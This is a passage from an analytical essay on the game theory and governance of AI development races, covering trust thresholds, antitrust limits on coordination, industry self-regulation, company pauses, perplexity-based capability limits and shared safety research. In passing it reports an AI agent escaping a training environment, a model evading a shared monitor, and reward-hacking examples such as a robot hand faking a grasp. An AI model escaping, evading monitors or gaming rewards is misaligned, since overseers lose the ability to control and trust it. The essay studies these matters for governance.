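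With these payoffs, *a* − *c* equals *K* − *G* and *d* − *b* equals *G*, so the trust threshold is *G*/*K*. Suppose *F* = 100, *S* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, so *G* is 20. If *K* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *K* is 25, they are in a stag hunt, but each has to be 80% sure that the other will hold back before it will do the same. If *K* is 40, each only has to be 50% sure.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* separates the probability of disaster, *q*, from how bad the disaster would be, *D*. Winning the race safely is worth *W*, losing it to a rival costs *W*, and if nobody builds the system, nothing changes. Building alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative, which makes the game a stag hunt, if

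*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint makes sense at any risk of disaster above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash thought that restraint made sense only at a probability of disaster "well north of 50%", but in this model the threshold is about 50% only for someone who considers disaster no worse than winning is good.

The essay concludes that an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible, as far as game theory is concerned, whenever the risk exceeds this level. It leaves open how much trust such an agreement would need. With these payoffs the trust threshold is (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*), which gives the following results if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good:

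| Risk of disaster | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough |
| 11% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

Just above 10%, the game is a stag hunt, but a developer with ordinary doubts about whether its rival will cooperate would still behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

According to the essay, fear of losing, however strong, never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer whose rival holds back has no one to lose to. But it does raise the amount of trust needed. At a 20% risk, the threshold is 44% if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 71% if losing is five times as bad. Askell and colleagues similarly treat enmity as increasing a company's exposure if it cooperates alone.

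People may also disagree about how good winning would be. A commenter on the essay suggested that a leader might expect a successful superintelligence to save him from ageing and death. If he therefore values winning as much as he fears disaster, he will see a prisoner's dilemma at any risk below 50%. The loser's AI, like the winner's, could also cause a disaster. In that case, the essay's author wrote in reply to a comment, holding back would be the better choice at a high enough risk, whatever the rival did, and trust would no longer matter.

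None of this settles which game countries are playing, and RAND has also published quite different analyses. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the model's equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

### What changes when the players are companies

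Abraham and colleagues, like most others in this dispute, write about states, but their reasoning applies to any two competitors. Companies probably have less to gain from winning than states do, because several can sell AI at once and coming second is still valuable. If *S* in the example were 80 instead of 20, *G* would fall from 20 to 5, and a much smaller danger would be enough to make the game a stag hunt.

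However, *K* includes only the harm the company itself would suffer, which can be a small part of the total harm, as the earlier example of a company worth £100 billion showed. A company might therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma over risks to the public and in a stag hunt over risks to its own survival.

The race also involves more than two companies. If one careless developer is enough to endanger everybody, a company has to trust all of its rivals. Suppose it has four, each with an 80% chance of cooperating, independently of the others. The chance that all four will cooperate is only 41%, below a threshold of 1/2. To reach that threshold, the company would have to be about 84% sure that each rival would cooperate.

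### Why repetition helps

A company that expects to meet the same rivals again has to consider how they will respond. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 is repeated, with a 50% chance of another round after each one. A developer can either defect every time or cooperate until its rival defects and then defect for good. On average, two cooperative developers get 6 each over the whole game. One that always defects against a cooperative rival gets 4 in the first round and an average of 1 after that, for a total of 5. Two that always defect get 2 each, and a cooperative developer whose rival always defects gets 1.

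With *a* = 6, *b* = 1, *c* = 5 and *d* = 2, the choice between the two strategies is a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/2. If the chance of another round is 80%, the threshold falls to 1/8. Askell and colleagues also argued, without numbers, that the prospect of future cooperation raises the value of cooperating now and the threat of retaliation lowers the value of betrayal. They concluded that one-round games were more likely to make people too pessimistic about AI races than too optimistic.

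This reasoning fails if everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both sides defect. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore brings no future reward either, and the same logic applies back to the first round.

Abraham and colleagues deal with this by assuming that AGI will end the game but that nobody knows when. It arrives in each round with probability *r*. If the countries' income before then doesn't depend on what they choose, the condition for lasting cooperation is *K* > *rG*. A country that defects gains an advantage for only one round, because its rival then accelerates too, but its defection makes the race more dangerous from then on. With *G* = 20 and *K* = 10, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, yet cooperation can last if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 50%.

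As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two sides have to notice a defection in time. Cooperation also becomes harder as AGI gets closer and *r* rises. A company that expects to build AGI within one or two rounds has almost the same incentives as in the one-round game.

### When rivals see different games

All of these models assume that both sides agree about the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own model, because countries with the same information may still judge the risks differently. Companies do seem to judge them differently. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that it is "probably non-negligible".

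Differences of this size can change which game a company is in. Suppose two companies both think a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, but one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The confident company is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever its rival does. The worried one is in a stag hunt and would hold back if it were at least 44% sure that its rival would too. But if the worried company knows how confident its rival is, it will expect the rival to race and will race as well. Askell and colleagues described this effect in words, arguing that a less cautious company sees little danger in defecting, so cautious ones expect it to defect and have more to fear if they hold back alone.

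Both companies can end up racing even if both are worried. Suppose each puts the risk at 20% and expects a worried company to cooperate, but doesn't know whether the other is worried. If each sees a 60% chance that the other is, both will hold back. If each sees only a 40% chance, both will race, although each would have cooperated if it had known the other's view.

Better measurement might bring the companies' views closer together, but AI is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They therefore expect rival states to disagree about the balance of power. Rival companies have to rely on much the same tests.

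A company also cannot convince its rival simply by announcing that it is worried and will cooperate, because a company that intends to defect has the same reason to make that promise. In both games, a defector does better if its rival cooperates. It gets 4 instead of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above, and 2 instead of 1 in the stag hunt with a threshold of 1/2.

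## How competing companies could assure one another, and what antitrust law allows

Rivals have more reason to believe a developer's promise if they can check it and if the developer would lose something by breaking it. Companies that want to assure one another therefore need a clear standard, a way to see whether each company meets it, and a consequence for those that do not.

Inspections, penalties and clear standards each affect how much the others can achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a developer gains 1 by skipping its safety tests, whatever its rival does. A penalty removes this incentive if the expected loss from it is more than 1. If inspectors catch half of the developers that skip tests, the penalty has to be above 2, and if they catch a tenth, it has to be above 10. A vague standard makes deterrence harder, because inspectors will also punish some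 developers that ran their tests. If they catch half of the careless developers but wrongly accuse 30% of the careful ones, being careful lowers a developer's chance of punishment by only 20 percentage points. The penalty then has to be above 5, and a careful developer can expect to lose at least 1.5 of its 3 points to false accusations. If a clearer standard cuts false accusations to 5%, a penalty of about 2.3 is enough.

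### Opening up in small steps

The third strategy Askell and colleagues proposed in 2019 was to open more of AI development to oversight, which would let others see whether a developer keeps its promises. But the first developer to open up takes a risk, because its rival may study its safety reports and publish nothing in return.

Developers can limit that risk by opening up gradually. Suppose two developers would each gain £20 million if both opened up fully. A developer that opened up alone would lose £60 million, and its rival would gain £30 million. If each had to choose once between opening up fully and not at all, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose they open up in ten equal steps, and each stops as soon as the other fails to match it. A developer that stays closed at the first step while its rival opens gains £3 million, which is £17 million less than it could have had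 from all ten steps. Its rival loses £6 million instead of £60 million. The trust threshold is now 6/(17 + 6), or about 26%.

At the last step, a company still gains more by withholding (£3 million) than by matching (£2 million), so gradual opening works best between companies that expect to need each other's cooperation for a long time.

Askell and colleagues' fourth strategy was to reward high safety standards and penalise low ones. For example, a government could buy only from developers that pass an independent audit, or investors could require one before funding them. These rewards help a careful developer even if its rivals are careless, so it doesn't need to trust them as much. But whoever gives the reward must be able to tell whether a developer's safety work is good or just well advertised.

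### Showing safeguards without showing progress

Openness could also make a race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, public information about capabilities can do this by revealing that the leader is only slightly ahead. This applies mainly to openness about progress, such as an AI model's test scores or the date of the next training run. A developer could instead disclose information about safety, such as the safety tests it ran, the share of its models' activity that it monitors, and any accidents. Rivals would learn that it was being careful without learning much about who was ahead.

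Developers cannot completely separate information about their safeguards from information about their models' capabilities. Their frontier safety frameworks are published policies that set out which capabilities call for which safeguards. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was monitoring Astra more strictly, it explained that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework. This justified the safeguard but also revealed to competitors how far OpenAI had got.

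Some agreements also require information about progress. If developers agree on a maximum speed, somebody has to check that none of them is secretly going faster. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that such an agreement can fail if violations take a long time to detect. Developers could show everything to an inspector, who would tell rivals only whether each developer has kept to the agreement. The inspector would have to be competent, independent and good at keeping secrets.

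### Inspections in the nuclear and chemical industries

Two American industries have tried to police themselves after disasters, with quite different results. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within a year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shares them with the members' chief executives and with the industry's mutual insurer, which considers them when setting premiums.

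*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, argues that the companies cooperated because an accident at one plant could threaten the future of all the others. But pressure from other companies was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's management, and its top executives left. INPO seems to have had the most influence when the regulator was ready to act.

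The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. It is difficult to say how much INPO contributed, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and power companies had a financial reason to keep their reactors running.

The chemical industry developed Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American trade association adopted the programme in 1988 and required all its members to follow its codes of practice. But in the early years companies assessed themselves, and the association had no serious penalty for those that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and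 Stephen Finger estimated in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) that plants owned by members released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by other companies.

In another paper from the same year, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme did reduce accidents at members' plants. One possible reason is that an explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a similar programme for AI might reduce failures that embarrass developers, but do less about dangers that fall mainly on the public.

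Both industries had written standards, but INPO also had inspectors, an insurer and a regulator behind it, which fits Askell and colleagues' explanation that government backing made the difference. Weaker competition may also have helped INPO. When it began, most American power companies had regional monopolies, so a company lost few customers by revealing its weaknesses to the others. Chemical companies compete with one another, and so do AI developers. An AI version of INPO would therefore have to protect its members' secrets better than INPO did, and would probably depend even more on a regulator.

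### Which agreements are legally risky

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, limits what competitors may agree on. American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Price-fixing is the standard example, and agreements to restrict output are usually treated the same way. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

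Safety is not an automatic defence under antitrust law. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that a group of competitors may not decide for itself that competition is dangerous. Companies have also used technical cooperation to avoid making improvements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Such cases give authorities reason to be suspicious when AI companies say they want to slow down together for the public's benefit.

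*AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examined many proposed kinds of cooperation on AI under European law and suggested ways to reduce the legal risk. European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows an exception if the agreement brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Under their approach, the legal risk depends heavily on the details of an agreement. Developers that let an independent body compare their safety tests, for instance, face less risk than developers that give each other their product plans.

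American courts have sometimes applied antitrust law more leniently to professions that regulate themselves, partly because clients find it hard to judge the quality of professional work. In *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation*, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who has worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued that standards set by a professional body of AI engineers might qualify for the same treatment. Buyers of AI systems also find quality hard to judge, but a rule that engineers adopt for their employers' benefit could look much like an agreement between the employers.

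The table below applies these principles to the kinds of cooperation developers have discussed. The ratings are rough because a court would also consider each company's market share and how the agreement worked in practice.

| What developers agree to do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Develop common safety tests that anyone can use | Low | Buyers can compare products more easily |
| Tell each other about accidents and security flaws | Low | Competition continues if prices and product plans stay out of it |
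| Let independent auditors check their safeguards | Low | Each company still decides what to build and sell |
| Tell each other about launch dates and training schedules | High | Rivals could use this to avoid competing |
| Refuse to do business with developers that fail a standard | High | It could be a boycott that keeps out new competitors |
| Delay models together or cap their capability | Highest | Customers wait longer for better products |

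Developers can therefore probably agree on a standard and on inspections without much legal risk. But if they act together to punish a developer that fails to meet the standard, for example through a boycott, they may break the law. It is safer to leave penalties to a regulator, an insurer or individual customers, which is another reason to prefer a scheme like INPO, backed by a regulator.

Companies may also ask the government for a rule that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar appeal in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist,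 Jakub Pachocki.

### OpenAI pauses on its own

A company that slows down alone makes no agreement, so it has little to fear from antitrust law. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened its security and monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it did smaller runs to see how its models behaved. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons, and noted that OpenAI's safety framework had committed the company to pausing if a model reached the Critical level.

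OpenAI therefore had a published standard and followed it. But rivals could not easily check the pause, since most of what they knew came from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also could not make them pause too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's response that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

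OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping both training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company later said this had come "at a real competitive cost". That makes the pause better evidence of good intentions than a promise would be, because a company that cared only about winning would be less willing to fall behind. But OpenAI also needed to fix its security for its own sake. Its pauses show that it will stop after a serious failure, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do about a danger that threatened only other people.

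That month OpenAI began to argue that pauses by individual companies were not enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for shared standards, including standards for when development should slow or stop. He wanted companies to start work on voluntary standards immediately, with or without government support, while Congress wrote mandatory ones.

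### The request for a waiver, and a lawsuit

A few days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan that depended on more cooperation than the law clearly allowed. In the first step, each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. He described some of this coordination as "legally challenging" and said it would need government support. The third step is coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones.

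In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought companies could begin their safety work without one. On 18 September, people who pay for chatbots sued the four companies named in the title, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

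To win, the subscribers will have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Companies that separately reach the same conclusion do not break this part of the law, even if they state that conclusion publicly. In August, OpenAI paused and Anthropic said it had no need to, which helps the defence. Even if the lawsuit turns out to be weak, it could discourage cooperation. Lawyers may now advise executives not to make the public statements of concern that Askell and colleagues thought could help rivals trust one another.

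Lawyers had raised the problem before Amodei's essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described developers' fear that working together would attract antitrust regulators, and quoted Anthropic's request for official guidance. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it. An article in Lawfare suggested that Congress could protect cooperation on safety as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Without a new law, the two federal antitrust agencies could announce that they would judge sincere safety research under the rule of reason.

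Critics suspect that developers want an antitrust exemption for reasons other than safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without an exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

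Agency guidance, the experts' preferred solution, would probably be enough for common tests, accident reports and audits, which carry little legal risk. A joint limit on speed is harder to protect, because guidance does not stop customers from suing. Such a limit could also do the most good, since in Gan's model it reduces the danger far more than extra safety research does. A waiver would allow companies to discuss a limit, but they would still need somebody to check it and punish those who broke it.

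### A limit that all developers could measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that developers might measure such a limit by comparing models' perplexity, which indicates how well they predict text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token, so a lower score means better predictions. Researchers usually report its logarithm.

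According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki gave log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between, fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. He expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. He suggested that developers agree not to go beyond a first limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, for example by developing a successor to current methods of monitoring models' written reasoning.

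A limit of this kind requires a score that is comparable across companies, and perplexity per token is not. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose one model divides a text into 1,300 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.76 per token, for a total of 988. Another model predicts the whole text equally well but divides it into 1,700 tokens. Its score is 988/1,700, or 0.58, so it appears to be far past 0.68. Developers could avoid this problem by testing their models on the same text and dividing the total by the number of characters.

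A limit based on perplexity has other problems that are harder to fix. Pachocki says that letting a model reason at length does not lower its perplexity, so a developer could make its system much more useful without moving closer to the limit. He therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. A developer near the limit would also have a reason to report a worse score than the true one, so someone independent would have to run the test. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is a better measure than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips.

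Publishing perplexity scores shows how far a developer has progressed but not what safeguards it has. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought common safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. The 2013 result suggests that the scores could also encourage a rival that learned it was close behind. Developers could enforce the same rule with less risk of encouraging rivals if an inspector received every developer's scores and announced only who had reached the limit.

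On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a company proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Constantin notes that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. If companies agreed to such limits without government involvement, their agreement would be the kind most likely to break antitrust law.

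On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. An evaluator inside the company could easily check a fixed waiting period, unlike a general promise to be careful.

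### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. They could give rivals much better evidence than a company's own announcements, because they can see how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that a developer has broken a commitment can report it, but the developer may lose only some of its reputation.

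The White House accord has the same weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The signatories committed themselves to four layers of controls and audits, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The article adds that Congress may later turn the accord into law, but for now it is only "morally binding".

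The accord at least has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. This order can work if the auditors spend the first month preparing. But a company that hires and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and the risk is greater if the standards are vague. Rivals will learn more from the audits if the auditors all use the same tests and publish whether each company passed.

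A law could add the missing consequence. It would also solve most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal limit have not made an agreement with one another. The two leading developers now say they want one. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. However, an American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, raises the same verification problem between states that trust each other much less than the companies do.

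## Sharing safety research between competing developers

Sharing safety research restricts developers less than a limit on development speed or an outside auditor would, because a developer can give its rivals a method for making AI systems safer and still compete with them over everything else. The developer can also keep using the method, since any number of developers can use it at once.

Suppose a monitoring method would cost £30 million to develop and be worth £20 million to each of two developers. Neither will pay for it alone, but if they split the cost, each pays £15 million for a net gain of £5 million. If the method cost only £15 million, either developer would pay for it alone if necessary, but each might wait for the other to develop and publish it.

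Sharing methods that make safety easier can also change developers' incentives. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two careful developers get 3 each and two careless ones get 1 each, while a careless developer facing a careful one gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. If a shared method raises a careful developer's payoff by more than 1, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, so the developer no longer needs to trust its rival. A smaller gain leaves the dilemma in place.

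When the winner takes everything, even a large cut in the overhead of safety work may not be enough to make safe behavior spread. If a shared method cut OpenAI's monitoring overhead from 20% to 5%, the level of risk above which safe behavior spreads in the model from *To regulate or not* would fall only from 0.72 to 0.68.

### The 2019 proposal for joint research

Askell and colleagues proposed joint research as the second of their four strategies. They meant deliberate collaboration between companies, which was rare in 2019, although AI researchers already learned a lot from each other's published work.

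*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues that joint research should help with all five of the factors that favour cooperation. If rivals solve a safety problem together, a careful developer loses less ground to a careless one. Joint projects also show who is working on what, so companies have less reason to suspect each other of secret work. Projects in areas such as health would give rivals a concrete example of what they could gain together. Rivals that had analysed the risks of a particular system together might also make better decisions about releasing it.

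Sharing research was difficult because companies may not want to publish results early, or at all, and their data and code are often hard to separate from their product plans. Some systems are also too easy to misuse to hand over for joint analysis. OpenAI faced this problem in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It released the model in stages and gave a few research partners access to it. Askell and colleagues thought experiments like this could make joint research less risky.

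"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" suggested starting with problems whose solutions many developers could use. Its examples included formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has certain properties), common benchmarks, datasets for safety research, and defences against the misuse of AI-generated media. Most of these help developers check or protect a system rather than build a more capable one, so a company that shares them loses little of its lead.

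### Openness about safety and openness about capabilities

Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that the effect of openness depends on whether a developer is open about its code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities, or goals and plans.

Bostrom was most worried about sharing code and scientific findings in the final stages of a race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. A leader may then be unable to pause. Bostrom gave the example of a control system that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can do this work and still be first, but one that is a month ahead would have to give up its lead. The same applies to safety measures that make a system slower or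 less capable.

Openness about safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. Outsiders may have more to contribute to safety than to capability. A developer can easily measure what its system can do but is more likely to fool itself about whether the system is safe, so an outside view helps more with safety. Outside researchers may also care more about safety because they do not profit from the product.

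Bostrom was less sure that developers should be open about their capabilities. Such openness helps governments and others prepare but could intensify the race. He favoured openness about goals, because a company that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to rush. For the same reason, he suggested that developers set up joint research ventures or own shares in one another.

Bostrom's worry is compatible with Gan's result that immediately publishing all capability findings slows a race. Nobody can get ahead in Gan's model, whereas Bostrom's developers still have different amounts of computing power and data, so one of them can win narrowly.

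Sharing can also give several developers the same weakness. Bostrom pointed out that AI systems built from the same code may all contain the same flaw. Likewise, if three developers rely on the same monitoring method, a model that learns to evade it at one company could probably evade it at the other two.

### Two early papers by rival developers

In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei, then at Google, was a lead author. The paper used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might behave well only when someone checks its work. It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or fail in a building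 unlike the one it trained in.

The paper was easy to share because it described problems and suggested experiments but contained little that would help a company build a better product. It gave researchers at rival companies a common list of problems to work on, but safety would not become easier to achieve until someone solved them.

The next year, Paul Christiano and other researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which described a method for training AI systems to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and chooses the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system trains by trial and error to get high scores from that model. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated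 robot learned to do a backflip.

The researchers also found a weakness in the method, which rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it.

### Whether learning from human feedback sped up the race

The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by OpenAI's Long Ouyang and colleagues, reported that people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI used the same technique for ChatGPT, released that November, and ChatGPT's success led Google and others to rush out their own products. Critics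 therefore argue that a safety method sped up the race by making AI much easier to sell.

Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that RLHF had made little difference to companies' profits so far, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that other people would have developed the method anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made progress more sudden once they found out what it could do. Finally, he argued that researchers needed a basic method of this kind before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise systems that people cannot easily evaluate.

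The results from 2022 partly support each side. Models trained only to imitate good answers also did better than the original GPT-3, so useful chatbots would probably have appeared without RLHF, but human feedback improved the models further. Christiano argues that others would have developed the method anyway. If they would have done so soon, the 2017 paper contributed less to the race, but also less to safety.

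If OpenAI and DeepMind had kept the method secret, they might have had a longer lead and more time to be careful, but their rivals would have had one fewer way to control the models they were building.

### When developers spend the gain on capability

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may also have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. The essay gives air travel as an example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes.

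The essay's model has a single developer, so competition plays no part in it. Call the amount of safety research *S* and the capability that the developer chooses *C*. The chance of avoiding a disaster is e^(−*C*/*S*). The developer gets *C* + *k* if it avoids a disaster and 0 if it does not, where *k* is how much better it considers having no AI than having a disaster. A small increase in capability raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of getting it by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives

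*C* = *S* − *k*, or 0 if *S* is less than *k*.

Safety research does not reduce the risk if capability rises in proportion to safety, because *C*/*S* stays the same. This happens if *k* = 0, and the chance of disaster is then always 63%. If *k* is positive, capability rises by a larger proportion than safety, so safety research makes a disaster more likely. With *k* = 1, for example, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 triples *C* from 1 to 3.

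The result depends on extra capability always being valuable. If capability above 3 were worth nothing to the developer, safety research would eventually reduce the risk. With *k* = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

| Safety research, *S* | Capability always valuable | Capability above 3 worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 53% | 53% |
| 10 | 59% | 26% |
| 30 | 62% | 10% |

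Competition gives developers another reason to use safety advances to increase capability. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a 2022 model of this by Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and others. In the model, companies can use a safety breakthrough to build riskier systems and outcompete their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. But if a company is already at a performance boundary, beyond which improvement is too expensive, it cannot use the breakthrough to go faster, so its systems become safer.

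Oddly, this means that a safety method is more likely to help if it goes to a reckless company, because such a company is more likely to be at the boundary already. A fairly careful company has been holding something back, and a small improvement in safety may persuade it to stop. Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough could itself help researchers push the boundary outwards, in which case some risk compensation would occur at the boundary too.

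*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, shows how a safety improvement can make disaster more likely. In its model, two states can each use the most powerful technology they know how to build, use a weaker version they understand better, or wait. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state starts ahead, and each use of the most powerful version carries a 22% risk of disaster. Both states can then avoid using that version until they have fully mastered the technology, and the race has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster. If research cuts the risk per use to 16%, both states use the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17%. These figures assume the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

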